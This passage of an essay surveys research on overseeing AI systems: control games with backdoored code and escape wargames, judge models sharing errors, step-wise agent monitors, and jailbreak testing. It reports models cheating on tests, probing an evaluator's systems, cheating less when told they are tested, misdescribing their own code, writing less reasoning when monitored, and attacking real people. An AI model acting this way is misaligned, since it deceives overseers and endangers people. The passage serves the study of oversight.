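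Debate did best because greater general ability made judges better but did not help debaters win more often. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped saboteurs more than overseers. However, stronger saboteurs were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker saboteurs.

These games need a referee, and in Wargames it was another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Gemini tended to reuse ideas. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. The 9.4% figure therefore partly reflects the kinds of stories Gemini tends to produce, and is poor evidence about how often people could contain a real system.

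### Contradictions in forecasts

Anyone can see that a forecast for 2028 is wrong if it gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, even though the result isn't known yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten consistency rules of this kind. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both.

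They measured each contradiction by the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee. Under their betting scheme, a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% loses 0.010, while one who gives them 89% and 1% loses 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the loss is larger when the probabilities are close to certainty.

The researchers then used questions with known outcomes to find out whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that inconsistency was a good guide to forecasting error.

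| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest rule, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, was unreliable. On the news questions, forecasters that broke it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, but both sets tested the same forecasters, which came from just eight language models. With ten rules compared, chance is also likely to have inflated the best rule's result.

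Part of the correlation arises because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. For comparison, error rates on part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The ten rules together had slightly higher correlations.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small OpenAI model's forecasts to follow chosen consistency rules more closely, but this didn't reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Even a useless forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the consistency checks.

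### Judges that share the system's mistakes

Companies often have one language model mark another's answers. This raises the same question as two chess engines that agree after learning from the same data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes by building on an earlier formula,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

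Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, so 82% agreement gives a k of 0. In the earlier example of two engines that shared training data, the same faults misled both in 5% of positions. Those engines would agree about 90.5% of the time, for a k of 0.47. Goel and colleagues refined the formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking the models' probabilities into account.

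They then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. This reversed the models' order on a multiple-choice version with known answers, where Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge will tend to agree with accurate models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem, because models from different companies can also make similar mistakes.

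More capable models also made more similar mistakes. As with engines, a tester can measure this overlap on questions with known answers, but it may be different on harder questions. Goel and colleagues also found that when a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, it gained more on tasks where the two models differed more.

### Monitoring an agent step by step

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and an overseer may want to stop one before it finishes. Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this with an e-process, the kind of running total that Turk and Polson use to monitor chess players. After each step, a second program called a verifier estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. The monitor then calculates

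M = P(scores so far in a failing run) / P(scores so far in a successful run),

and flags the run if M reaches 1/α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. If each new score is twice as likely in a failing run, given the scores before it, M reaches 16 after four steps and 32 after five, so the monitor stops the agent at the fifth step. In theory, it will interrupt at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, however long they last.

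In practice, the monitor has to learn both probabilities from past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the guarantee then holds only with high probability over the choice of past runs. The new runs must also resemble the old ones, and someone must know which of the old runs succeeded.

That is feasible for a coding task with good automatic tests, but much harder for deception. A deception monitor would need many runs known to be honest, and any unnoticed deception among them would train it to accept similar behaviour. Turk and Polson's test has the same weakness if the player was already cheating in the reference games.

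### Attacks on safeguards and on the score

Adversarial testing has carried over more directly. The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, has people look for ways around the safety rules of AI models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time needed to find a general one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

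The time testers take to find a successful attack is a more useful measure than a pass or fail, because it shows how much effort an attack takes. It still depends on the testers' skill and which ideas they happen to try. KataGo also looked secure after its developers trained it against known attacks, until someone trained a new adversary that beat it.

An AI agent may also attack the test itself. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage. A model that got in might be able to record a success it hadn't achieved, so testers need to protect the scoring system from the model. AISI also uses a monitor to look for cheating, but the monitor can miss cases, so AISI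 treats its counts as lower bounds.

### Systems that recognise a test

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one sentence in one task, so other tests might show a smaller effect or none.

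If the effect is real, repeating the test won't correct it. A tester who ran the labelled version 10,000 times would get a very precise estimate of 7%, about a fifth of the rate without the label.

Comparing the two versions checks whether the system behaves consistently. Telling an honest system that it is being tested shouldn't change whether it cheats, so a large difference reveals a problem even if nobody knows how the system behaves in ordinary use. But equal rates of cheating wouldn't prove that the system is honest, because it may have recognised both versions as tests, just as an engine may misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way.

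The post also describes how a model's account of its own work can mislead a judge. In some runs, the automatic graders seemed to have raised false alarms, because Fable 5.2's description of its solution seemed fine. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the description differed from those in the code by enough to change what the solution did.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to Ifeng's news article on these findings, *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.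 OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, leaving the monitor less to read.

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of this awareness.

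A model can also use test awareness as an excuse for bad behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

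### Proofs and research proposals

Mathematics offers something close to the certainty of a tablebase. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Someone who can't understand the proof can still run the checker, and it will reject a bad step however persuasive the AI system that wrote the proof is. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since a valid proof of a slightly different theorem will also pass. But reading the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand.

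No program can check in this way whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests models against the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. Each of its 92 questions asks which of two proposals the researchers preferred. People often disagree about a proposal's value, as Anthropic explains, so the team looked for cases where the researchers agreed and used that agreement as the standard.

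With only 92 questions, the benchmark can't measure a model's judgement precisely. If a model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the model might be doing little better than guessing.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. With more time, the experts might agree more, or might prefer a different proposal.

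Even careful experts would be an awkward standard for a model with better judgement, because the model would be marked wrong whenever it was right and they were wrong. Using only pairs of proposals on which the experts agree probably removes many of these cases, but it also removes the hard questions on which better judgement would be most useful. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would give better evidence than anyone's opinion, but it could take months per pair, whereas Fishtest can finish a short game in about half a minute.
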